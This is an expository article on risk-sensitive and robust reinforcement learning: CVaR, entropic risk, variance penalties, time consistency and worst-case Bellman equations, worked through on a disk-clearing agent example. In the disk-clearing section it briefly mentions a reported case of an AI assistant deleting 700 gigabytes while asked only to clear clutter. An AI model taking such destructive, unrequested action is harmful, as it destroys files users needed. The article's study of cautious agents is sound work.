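# Risk-sensitive and robust reinforcement learning for cautious agents

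## Known odds, unknown odds and the decision model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The usual goal is a high average reward, which suits a program that plays board games better than one that drives a car, trades options or deletes files. A strategy with an excellent average can still occasionally end in disaster, and the average comes from a model of the world that may be wrong. Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as the two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real tasks: learned strategies fail to account for rare catastrophes, and they perform much worse when the real environment differs from the one they were learned in.

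Researchers have developed two changes to the objective that make an agent more cautious. A risk-sensitive objective still uses one model of the environment but scores the whole spread of outcomes, so that bad or widely scattered results count for more than they would in an average. A robust objective keeps the average but calculates it under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. The two are equivalent under certain conditions. Where they are not, a designer has to know which kind of caution the agent needs and how each kind affects its behavior in situations it has never met.

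### The decision model

Both objectives start from the same description of a decision problem, the Markov decision process. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define it by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action. Each transition has a reward, and a starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

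A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The most general policies assign each action a probability that can depend on everything that has happened so far. The simplest always choose the same action in the same state. Grand-Clément points out that these are also the easiest to put into practice, since a hospital, for example, would struggle to explain why it chose a patient's treatment at random.

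When the agent follows a policy it collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their total over one episode, possibly discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, though it can equal 1 in a task that stops after a few steps. The return is random, because the same policy in the same environment can do better or worse by chance. Its mean is the expected return (some authors, including Grand-Clément, call the mean the "return"), and the classical problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

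One of Grand-Clément's small examples shows how much a policy's return can depend on the transition probabilities. From a start state, the agent picks one of two actions, each of which leads to a good state or a bad one. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The first action reaches the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. An agent that always takes the first action has probability p of being in the good state on every second step, so its expected return is γp + γ³p + γ⁵p + …, which sums to γp/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, the same policy has an expected return of about 4.3 if p is 0.9 and about 0.5 if p is 0.1.

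In practice the agent seldom knows p. It has records of past transitions, and the natural approach is to count how often each action led to each next state, then plan as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. The agent's single best estimate of how the environment responds to its actions is called the nominal model. Grand-Clément warns that expected return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the estimate may not do well under other probabilities, even nearby ones. A statistician can put a confidence interval around each estimated probability, narrower where there are more observations. The models that fit inside all the intervals form one example of an ambiguity set, the set of models a robust agent guards against.

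### Risk and ambiguity

An agent can be uncertain about how the next transition will turn out, which it would not know even with a perfect model, and about whether its model is right. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. They argue that the second often matters more. In autonomous driving, for instance, they take the systems to be nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Economists use the older terms risk, for uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

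In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference between known and unknown odds with two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But whichever colour they bet on, most would rather draw from Urn II than from Urn I.

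No set of probabilities fits those choices. Someone who prefers red from Urn II apparently thinks red has less than an even chance in Urn I. By the same reasoning, black has less than an even chance there too, and the two chances must add up to one. So these people are not avoiding a lower probability of winning. They are avoiding a probability they cannot pin down. (A small minority goes the other way and prefers Urn I for both colours, which is just as hard to square with probabilities.)

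Ellsberg's second case uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets should not change the ranking, since yellow pays the same in each, but it reverses it. In each pair, the more popular bet is the one with a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

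Ellsberg's evidence about human behaviour was informal. He put the questions to colleagues and others under what he described as nonexperimental conditions. The answers carry some weight because a number of sophisticated people stuck to them after thinking through the conflict with L. J. Savage's axioms of rational choice. Savage was one of these people when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg also proposed a rule that reproduces the pattern. It scores each bet by a weighted average of its expected payoff under the best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected payoff under any estimate the bettor still considers reasonable. The more confidence the bettor has in the best estimate, the more weight it gets. If winning is worth 6 and the best estimate gives each of the three colours an equal chance, a bet on red is worth 2 under any reasonable estimate. A bet on black is worth 2 under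 the best estimate and 0 under the worst, so with a weight of 1/4 on the best estimate it scores 0.5. If a sample from the urn leaves the best estimate unchanged but raises its weight to 3/4, the bet on black scores 1.5, because the added evidence reduces the penalty for ambiguity.

Ellsberg imagined an exasperated defender of Savage objecting that your best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. The cautious person replies that the estimate rests on very little evidence. It will do for a bet of pennies, but when the stakes are high it is sensible to ask how much one might lose under reasonable assumptions. Ellsberg declined to rule on who was right, and neither argument seems to me close to decisive.

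A designer who trains an agent on expected return in effect sides with Savage's defender. Expected return doesn't account for risk, since a certain 7 and a gamble that averages 7 get the same score. It doesn't account for ambiguity either, since it uses one number for each probability, however much evidence supports that number.

An agent can also hold a belief over many models and average its expected return across them, which is the risk-neutral starting point in Eriksson and Dimitrakakis. In a long task, holding such a belief can change what the agent does, because information gathered early is useful later. It makes no difference in a single bet, where an agent that thinks every failure rate between 0 and 10% is equally likely scores the bet exactly as if it knew the rate was 5%.

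Han and colleagues concede that a designer could merge the two kinds of uncertainty, but they give an example of what would be lost. A policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure how incomes are distributed. One option is to blend all the plausible distributions into one and look at its bottom 5%, which describes the poor as the policymaker imagines them. The other is to calculate the average income of the poorest 5% under each plausible distribution separately, and then look at the lowest half of those averages. This protects the poor against the policymaker's mistakes about the distribution, which is a different and arguably better aim.

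### Four ways to clear a disk

The following example uses invented numbers, but the task is ordinary. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported on an AI assistant that deleted 700 gigabytes when a developer wanted to clear clutter from a computer.

An agent must free up space on a nearly full disk. It receives a reward of +10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails by destroying files somebody needed. This is a Markov decision process with one starting state, four actions, and an episode that ends after one step, so the return is a single reward and a policy is just a choice of action. If the agent chooses a tool that fails with probability p, the expected return is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p.

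| Action | Evidence | Estimated failure probability | Plausible range | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar script | 100 failures in 1,000 uses | 10% | 7–13% | 7 |
| B: newer tool | no failures in 18 uses | 5% | 0–30% | 8.5 |
| C: ask a person | a certain +3 | none | none | 3 |
| D: another tool | the model contains no failure | 0% | none in the model | 10 |

Action A is risky but hardly ambiguous. It goes wrong one time in ten, and after a thousand uses there is little doubt about that figure. Taking it is like drawing from Ellsberg's Urn II.

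Action B is closer to Urn I after a small sample. Its 5% comes from a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the first use. After k failures in n uses, the estimate under that prior is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so no failures in 18 uses gives 1/20. B's range is much wider than A's because 18 uses are too few to rule out much. A tool that fails 30% of the time would still get through 18 uses without a failure about once in 600 attempts. Both ranges in the table are set to roughly that standard. At the more usual 95% standard, they would shrink to about 8–12% for A and 0–15% for B, so their width depends partly on which standard the designer chooses.

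Ellsberg described much the same contrast between a familiar practice and an innovation. People know how the results of the familiar practice vary, even if they vary a lot. The best available estimates may suggest that the innovation's results vary no more, but people doubt whether those estimates mean anything.

Action C gives up most of the possible gain in exchange for certainty. Its expected return is higher than a tool's only if the tool fails more than 7 times in 30, or about 23% of the time.

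Action D looks perfect because the nominal model gives it zero probability of failure. That zero can come from real knowledge. It can also come from counting alone, since without the uniform prior, B's record of no failures in 18 uses would also give an estimate of exactly 0%. Or the designer may never have listed failure as a possible outcome. Nothing in the model distinguishes these three cases. Ellsberg remarked in passing that confidence in familiar odds can be self-deceptive, because it may depend on ignoring some treacherous possibility.

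An agent that maximises expected return ranks D first, then B, then A, and asking a person last. Which objective would rank A above B, and under which would anything about D seem wrong?

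## Objectives computed from the distribution of returns

A risk-sensitive score must reflect the spread of returns, which the mean ignores. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) mention a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 50, but most people would prefer a guaranteed 50. Many scores reproduce that preference. The most common in reinforcement learning are a variance penalty, exponential utility and CVaR, and they rank the four ways to clear a disk very differently.

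### A penalty on variance

The simplest score subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

score = E[X] − λ Var(X)

Here X is the return and λ sets how heavily the agent penalises variance. The idea comes from finance, where Markowitz popularised it in 1952. A tool that pays +10 when it works and −20 when it fails has two outcomes 30 apart, so its variance is 900p(1 − p) for a failure probability p. The variance is 81 for the familiar script A and 42.75 for the newer tool B. With λ = 0.05, A's score drops from 7 to 2.95, just under the certain 3 for asking a person (C), and B's drops from 8.5 to 6.36.

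Good surprises raise the variance as much as bad ones. Suppose that asking a person gives a reward of 3 nine times out of ten and 33 the tenth time. The mean is 6 and the variance 81, so the score is 1.95, and the agent prefers a certain reward of 3. Or suppose the agent must choose between a tool that fails and destroys the files nine times in ten and one that always does. The first scores −21.05 and the second −20, so the agent picks the second. In both cases it picks a dominated option, meaning that the alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of reward, and more likely to reach some.

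Using the standard deviation instead of the variance does not fix this. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that the mean combined with a multiple of the standard deviation has the same flaw, even though it is central to classical approaches to risk in finance.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, for λ = 1/2, the variance penalty agrees with a well-behaved measure of risk as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1. For other values of λ the limit is 1/(2λ), which is 10 when λ = 0.05. A's success is 3 above its mean and B's is 1.5 above, so their scores are sound. In both perverse cases, the good outcome is 27 above the mean, which is over the limit. A variance penalty is therefore least reliable in tasks with rare, large successes.

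### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave the field its name. They studied a decision maker with constant sensitivity to risk, whose utility (the worth of a return to that decision maker) follows an exponential curve:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx)) / β

With β above zero, the curve is steep for low returns and flat for high ones, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. The agent's score is the certain return with the same expected utility as the gamble:

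score = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)]

This is entropic risk in reward form (finance texts give it the opposite sign). As β approaches zero, the score approaches the mean, and a negative β makes the agent seek risk.

With β = 0.1, exp(−βX) is 0.37 for a success and 7.39 for a failure, so each failure weighs twenty times as much as a success. For A the average is 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.07, and −10 ln 1.07 gives a score of −0.68. B scores 3.30, barely more than the score for asking a person.

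For small β, the score is approximately E[X] − (β/2) Var(X). At β = 0.1, this approximation is the variance penalty used above, which gave A 2.95 and B 6.36. The approximation is poor here because it uses only the distribution's mean and variance, and these tools have rare, large failures. A designer who treats the two objectives as interchangeable could badly misjudge how cautious the agent will be.

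### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst return possible under the model.

When there are only a few possible outcomes, the boundary of the worst fraction usually falls partway through the probability of one of them. Rockafellar splits that outcome's probability at the boundary. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of B's outcomes consists of all its failures (5%) and enough successes to make up the other 5%, so its CVaR is the average of −20 and 10, which is −5. Rockafellar and Uryasev had avoided the problem in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) by assuming continuous outcomes, and they extended the definition to discrete outcomes in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

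Their most useful contribution was a formula that makes CVaR easy to optimise. They wrote it for losses. For rewards it becomes

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(0, η − X)] }

The formula takes a target η and subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by α. The target that maximizes the result is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For B at α = 0.1, that target is 10 and the average shortfall is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the formula again gives 10 − 1.5/0.1 = −5. An algorithm can search for the policy and the target together, without locating the edge beforehand.

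| Action | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | Entropic, β = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar script | 7 | 2.95 | −0.68 | 4 | −20 |
| B: newer tool | 8.5 | 6.36 | 3.30 | 7 | −5 |
| C: ask a person | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D: no failure in the model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Leaving D aside, an agent that maximises CVaR uses B when α is above about 0.21 and asks a person when α is lower, but never picks A. No positive setting of λ or β would put A above B either, because under the nominal model the two tools have the same possible outcomes and B fails half as often. None of these scores depends on the number of recorded uses, which is 18 for B and 1,000 for A. D scores 10 on all of them because the distribution used to score it contains no bad outcomes.

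### What makes a measure of risk coherent

The dominated choices above suggest that a score should meet some minimum requirements. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four, and applied the word "coherent" to measures that meet them all. For a score ρ on rewards, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount c to the return adds c to the score.
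- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by k > 0 multiplies the score by k.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so that combining two ventures never counts against them.

The mean and CVaR meet all four. Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation fails only monotonicity, which is the property that rules out dominated choices. The variance penalty meets only translation invariance. Entropic risk is monotone and translation invariant but fails the other two. (Any coherent score also equals the lowest mean over some set of alternative distributions, which is where risk-sensitive and robust objectives begin to meet.)

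Failing monotonicity is plainly a defect, but it's less clear that an agent should scale its caution in proportion to the stakes. If every reward in the example doubles, B's entropic score at β = 0.1 goes from 3.30 to −10.50, while C's goes from 3 to 6. So an agent that would use B on an ordinary disk would ask a person about one that mattered twice as much. A CVaR agent would make the same choice for both. Rockafellar reports that the scaling requirement has drawn criticism on various fronts, and offers a broader definition of coherence without it. The entropic behaviour looks better for an agent that can do irreversible damage. However, the effect of a given β depends on the units of reward, so a harmless-looking change of scale in a training program can make the agent more or less cautious.

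Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility function. According to *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Müller proved that the exponential is the only curved utility function whose certainty equivalent is a monetary risk measure, meaning it is monotone and translation invariant. These properties make planning over many steps much easier.

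### Risk once per episode or at every step

In *Tutorial on Risk-averse Decision Making and Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) warned that risk aversion has the most pitfalls in reinforcement learning and online learning. Many of these pitfalls involve time. A designer can apply a static risk measure once to the total return, or apply an iterated one backwards from the last step. The iterated measure scores the possible outcomes of the last step, treats that score as if it were a reward, and then scores the step before in the same way. Both procedures give the same answer for the mean.

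Static and iterated CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose the agent uses script A on two disks in a row, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. Both uses fail with probability 0.01, for a total of −40, and exactly one fails with probability 0.18, for a total of −10. The worst tenth of episodes contains all the double failures and half of the single ones, so static CVaR is −13. Iterated CVaR is −40, or −20 for each use, because it takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth. After ten uses, it would equal the return from ten failures in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion under the model.

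Entropic risk gives −1.35 for the two disks in both its static and iterated versions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that without discounting, the two versions are equivalent for the whole family of measures they survey. This cannot be true of CVaR, which belongs to that family, because its two versions give −13 and −40.

Static CVaR is easier to explain to the people who have to set α, but the agent may need to keep track of how much reward it has collected to follow the best policy. In an example with α = 0.2, the agent can use only script A on the first disk, and can either use B or ask a person on the second. Always using B on the second disk gives a static CVaR of −2.5, and always asking gives −2. The best plan is to ask after a success and use B after a failure, which gives 0.75.

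If the agent faced only the second disk, it would ask, because B's CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.5 and asking is worth 3. But once it has destroyed files on the first disk, it is already in the worst fifth of episodes. Within that fifth every unit of reward counts equally, so the agent acts as if it were risk-neutral and takes the gamble with the higher mean. The accident therefore makes the agent less careful. The objective is not time-consistent, so an agent that solves the problem again partway through can arrive at a different plan. Iterated CVaR is time-consistent, and an agent that optimizes it asks in both cases.

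Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel (2008), in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, find it paradoxical that an agent that knows its current state should care how likely it was to end up in a different one. They also measured how much step-by-step planning can reduce the mean return. In a two-step problem with six states, they maximised the mean return subject to at least a 50% chance of a positive return. Planning the whole episode at once gave a mean of 1.12. Imposing the condition separately at each intermediate state, so that the agent could plan backwards, gave 0.92. With randomised actions, the two means were 1.32 and 1.29. One toy problem can't establish the typical loss, but it shows that the loss may be large or trivial depending on which policies the designer allows.

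### Adding the reward so far to the state

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve a Markov decision process, works backwards and finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the choice. Static CVaR violates this assumption. The standard fix, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced for CVaR in 2011, is to add the missing information to the state.

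The method relies on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Once the target η is fixed, the agent minimises the expected amount by which its return falls short of η. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the state also records the reward so far and, with discounting, the accumulated discount. The algorithm solves this larger problem for each candidate target and keeps the best one.

In the two-disk example, the best target is 13. After a success, the agent has 10 and needs 3 more. Asking a person supplies exactly 3, while B leaves an average shortfall of 1.15. After a failure, the agent has −20 and needs 33. Neither action can supply that much. Asking leaves a shortfall of 30, while B leaves an average of 24.5.

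*More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) extended the approach to general utility functions. This makes the problem larger, because the running reward can take a continuum of values. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods typically have to discretize this continuum or approximate the value function. Another line of work carries a changing risk level from state to state instead of a running reward, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) finds basic limits to that approach.

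An agent with exponential utility doesn't need to track the reward it has already collected. That reward multiplies exp(−βX) by the same factor for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. Without discounting, entropic risk therefore satisfies the principle of optimality, meaning that a single policy is best for the whole problem and for every later part of it. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that other risk measures generally lack this property.

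### How discounting wears caution away

Discounting removes this convenience by making the best action depend on the time. It shrinks later rewards, and an agent with exponential utility is less cautious when the stakes are small. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) reports this time dependence for several kinds of process.

Suppose an agent with β = 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.99 meets an identical full disk at every step. On the first disk, B scores −1.31 and asking scores 3, so the agent asks. But at step t the agent behaves as if its β were 0.15 × 0.99ᵗ. Within 40 steps this value falls below about 0.103, where B scores higher than asking. From then on the agent uses B every time, although the disks and the tool have not changed.

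Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through a similar example from Jaquette (1976). Every second period, an agent chooses between a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 1/2 and β = 1, the best static policy is to take the safer gamble once and the riskier one every time after that. Under the iterated objective, the agent always takes the safer gamble. Osogami (2012) made the same criticism in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, using the example of a traveller whose preference between two routes reverses simply because time has passed.

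An iterated entropic objective with a constant β is thus a natural substitute. However, Naskar, T A and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, recall an earlier result that the static and iterated objectives can rank policies differently. If rewards are never negative and every policy eventually finishes the task, the gap between the two optimal values is at most K(1 − γ) on a scale from 0 to 1, where K bounds the average length of an episode. At γ = 0.9, this bound is uninformative unless episodes last fewer than ten steps on average.

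Naskar and colleagues therefore also tested the substitute directly, on a grid of 4 by 12 squares with a cliff along one edge. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and a fall carried a penalty of 30. The shortest route ran beside the cliff, where the agent slipped 2% of the time, while in the top row it never slipped. Agents trained without risk aversion took the short route. With the risk parameter at 0.0001, one of the two risk-sensitive algorithms behaved similarly, and at 10 both favoured routes farther from the cliff. The bound doesn't cover this task because the rewards were negative, and the grid is tiny, but the substitute did make the agents more cautious, as expected.

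Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, show how strongly discounting and risk aversion interact. Their agent crosses a grid toward one of six cells, each with a different delay and payoff distribution. They combined three levels of risk aversion with two kinds of discounting and got six different best targets. Under exponential discounting, the most risk-averse agent chose a guaranteed payoff of 20 at a middling distance. Under hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, it chose the farthest cell, which paid 30 or 40. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting made the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and the risk-averse agents a farther one.

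They also proved that an agent with a smooth, strictly increasing utility becomes risk-neutral in the long run if discounting shrinks the weight of the future to zero. An agent optimizing CVaR may instead become indifferent to everything that follows once it has accumulated enough reward to be safely above its target. Both problems are worrying in an agent meant to run for a long time, because a late accident is as bad for everyone else as an early one.

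### Learning from sampled episodes

Dynamic programming needs a known model and a manageable number of states. In larger problems, agents often learn by policy gradients. The algorithm runs many episodes, estimates how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect the objective, and adjusts the parameters to improve it. The usual version for CVaR, which dates to Tamar and colleagues in 2015, uses only the worst fraction α of the episodes, so with α = 0.05 it uses 50 episodes from a batch of 1,000.

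Besides this waste, the agent may fail to learn from its successes, because the worst episodes contain few examples of good behaviour. Greenberg and colleagues called this "blindness to success". *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds that the learning signal can vanish when rewards take only a few values. If every episode in the worst tenth returned −20, as with script A, comparing them would not show what to change. The paper therefore supplements the CVaR gradient with the gradient of a quantile, the return at a given rank in the distribution.

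*Return Capping* (2025) learns from every episode but cuts off high returns at a cap. This can work because, for a fixed target η, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula rearranges to a constant plus (1/α) E[min(X, η)], so maximising the average return capped at η also maximises the formula's value. Most of these methods learn policies that ignore the reward accumulated so far, even though the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on the history. Several studies have found that these simpler policies work well in practice, so the loss may often be tolerable.

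Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and action. After each step, the algorithm takes its predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies every value by the discount factor, adds the reward just received, and moves its earlier prediction toward the result. The agent can then compute any of the scores in the table from the learned distribution.

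An agent that learns the distribution of returns still needs to keep track of the rewards it has already received. If it always chose the action with the best CVaR for the remaining return, it would ask a person about the second disk whatever had happened on the first, and would get −2 instead of 0.75. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires et al., 2025) therefore combines learned distributions with a running reward, called "stock". Moghimi and colleagues extended this to other kinds of discounting and to a wide class of risk measures that includes entropic risk. Their agent adds the stock to the predicted remaining return, converts the sum back to its value at the start of the episode, and scores the result.

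On 50 Atari games with hyperbolic discounting, a version of the agent that kept its initial preferences outscored one that reset them at every step in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. This is good evidence that the method scales to large problems. It is little evidence about whether the agents avoid disasters, because the two versions differed in how they handled time, not risk.

Guarantees on the speed of learning are also recent. For the iterated entropic objective, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) bounds the number of samples an agent needs when it can query a simulator, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) covers learning from a fixed set of past data. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that never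 end, where the agent learns from one continuous stream of experience. Its method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to reduce the error to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. The proof assumes that under every policy the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents such as deleting the only copy of a file.

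## Worst-case objectives over a set of environment models

All the risk-sensitive scores rank tool B above script A, because they take B's estimated failure rate of 5% at face value. A robust objective does not. It scores each policy by its expected return under whichever model in the ambiguity set is worst for that policy:

robust value of a policy = min over models P in the set of E_P[return]

The agent then picks the policy with the highest robust value. One can imagine an adversary that sees the policy before choosing the model. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes such a decision maker as risk neutral but ambiguity averse.

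Suppose the ambiguity set for each way of clearing the disk is its range of plausible failure rates. The worst plausible rate is 13% for A and 30% for B, so their worst-case expected returns are 10 − 30 × 0.13 = 6.1 and 10 − 30 × 0.30 = 1. Asking a person (C) is still worth 3. This agent uses A, and it would rather ask than use B. D still scores 10 because its range contains only a failure rate of zero.

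### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of the single list in an ordinary one. J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave studied a version in 1973. The standard theory comes from two independent works, Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, published in a journal in 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005).

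Let V(s) be the best expected return an agent can get from state s onward. In an ordinary decision process, the Bellman equation calculates V(s) from the values of the states that can follow. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here P(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions the adversary can choose from when the agent takes action a in state s.

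Suppose running a cleaning tool leads to a clean disk (worth 10), a half-cleaned disk (worth 4) or lost files (worth −20), with nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Running the tool gives an immediate reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The average value of the next state is 5.8, so the ordinary update gives −1 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 4.22. If the adversary can move up to a tenth of the probability, it does the most damage by moving that tenth from the clean disk to the lost files. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average falls to 2.8, and the robust update gives −1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 1.52. If leaving the disk alone is worth 2, an ordinary agent runs the tool and a robust one does not.

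Robust value iteration repeats this update for every state until the values converge. Iyengar proved that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration. He also proved that a policy without randomness or memory can achieve the best worst-case return.

With thousands of possible next states, finding the worst distribution looks expensive. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a shortcut for an adversary that can move a fraction ρ of the probability. The algorithm searches for a single number, a cap c on the next-state values:

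min over p of E_p[V] = max over c of { E[min(V, c)] − ρ(c − min V) }

In the example, the best cap is 10, which again gives 5.8 − 0.1 × 30 = 2.8. The expectation on the right uses only nominal probabilities. This is convenient for an agent that learns from samples, because its samples come from the nominal model and never from the adversary's.

Chi and colleagues report that learning a robust policy for this kind of set takes no more simulator samples than learning an ordinary one, and sometimes fewer. Other sets can require many more. In *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, Wang, Zou and Wang (2024) analyse an algorithm that learns without storing a model. For sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, described below, their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/p², where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability, so a p of one in a thousand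 contributes a factor of a million.

The extra computing time for robustness is usually tolerable. Nilim and El Ghaoui write in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", but Iyengar measured a larger difference. With 500 states, robust value iteration took about twice as long as standard value iteration, and with 2,000 states it took 650 seconds, compared with 136 for the standard method. Both methods needed nearly the same number of iterations, and Iyengar warned that neither program was optimised.

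### Why the set has to be rectangular

In the update above, the adversary's choice of distribution for one state-action pair did not restrict its choices for other pairs. A set of models is called rectangular if this holds for every pair.

The Bellman equation depends on the adversary's current choice not restricting its later ones. The algorithm can then work out the most damaging later choices first, summarise them in the values V(s′), and use those values to find the most damaging current choice. If the current choice restricted later ones, the value of s′ would depend on how the agent got there, and one number per state would not be enough.

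This convenience can produce absurd beliefs, as Iyengar shows with a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Because the number of red balls is known, the chance of red is exactly 1/3. But a rectangular adversary can use a different mix of blue and green for each announcement. For the first, it can assume that all 60 balls are green, so the chance of "not green" is 1/3. If the agent hears "not green", the adversary can then assume that all 60 are blue, so the chance of red given that announcement is also 1/3. The product is 1/9, so the robust agent values a bet on red at a third of what it is worth.

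A rectangular adversary can also change its choice of transition probabilities each time the agent returns to the same state. Iyengar thinks this may be reasonable for a driver in a road network, since traffic can change before the driver returns to a junction. It may not be reasonable in a data network, where everything happens much faster. Nilim and El Ghaoui build their uncertainty sets on the assumption that the probabilities never change, but solve the problem in which they can change, because the problem with fixed probabilities seems hard.

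In a discounted task that never ends, the difference disappears if the policy depends only on the current state, because the adversary's best reply is then the same on every visit to that state. Iyengar adds that an agent facing a fixed environment should use a policy that learns. Learning cannot raise the guaranteed return, because the adversary can choose the worst model from the start, and no policy beats the robust one in that model. But learning can greatly improve the actual return when the real environment is milder than the worst case. An agent that has used B 500 times without an accident should stop planning for a 30% failure rate, which it cannot do if it follows a robust policy computed once in advance.

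A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, makes the adversary choose for all the actions in a state together. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* notes that many of the useful properties still hold. However, deterministic policies may no longer be good enough. Suppose the adversary can break one of two working tools, and must decide which before the agent picks one. An agent that always picks the same tool gets −20, because the adversary breaks that tool, while an agent that picks by tossing a coin expects −5.

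*Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) defends rectangular sets, despite their well-known limitations, because they are simple and an algorithm can solve the resulting problems.

### Limiting how often things go wrong

A rectangular adversary picks the worst case for every state and action at once. Over ten disks, with the plausible ranges as the uncertainty sets, it gives B a 30% failure rate every time, so always using B earns a total of 10. Always asking a person earns 30, and always using A earns 61.

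Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, consider it too pessimistic to assume that the worst values all occur together, since in practice they rarely do. They let transition probabilities and rewards depart from their nominal values in at most D states. This couples the worst-case choices across states, because each state that departs from its nominal values reduces the number of others that can.

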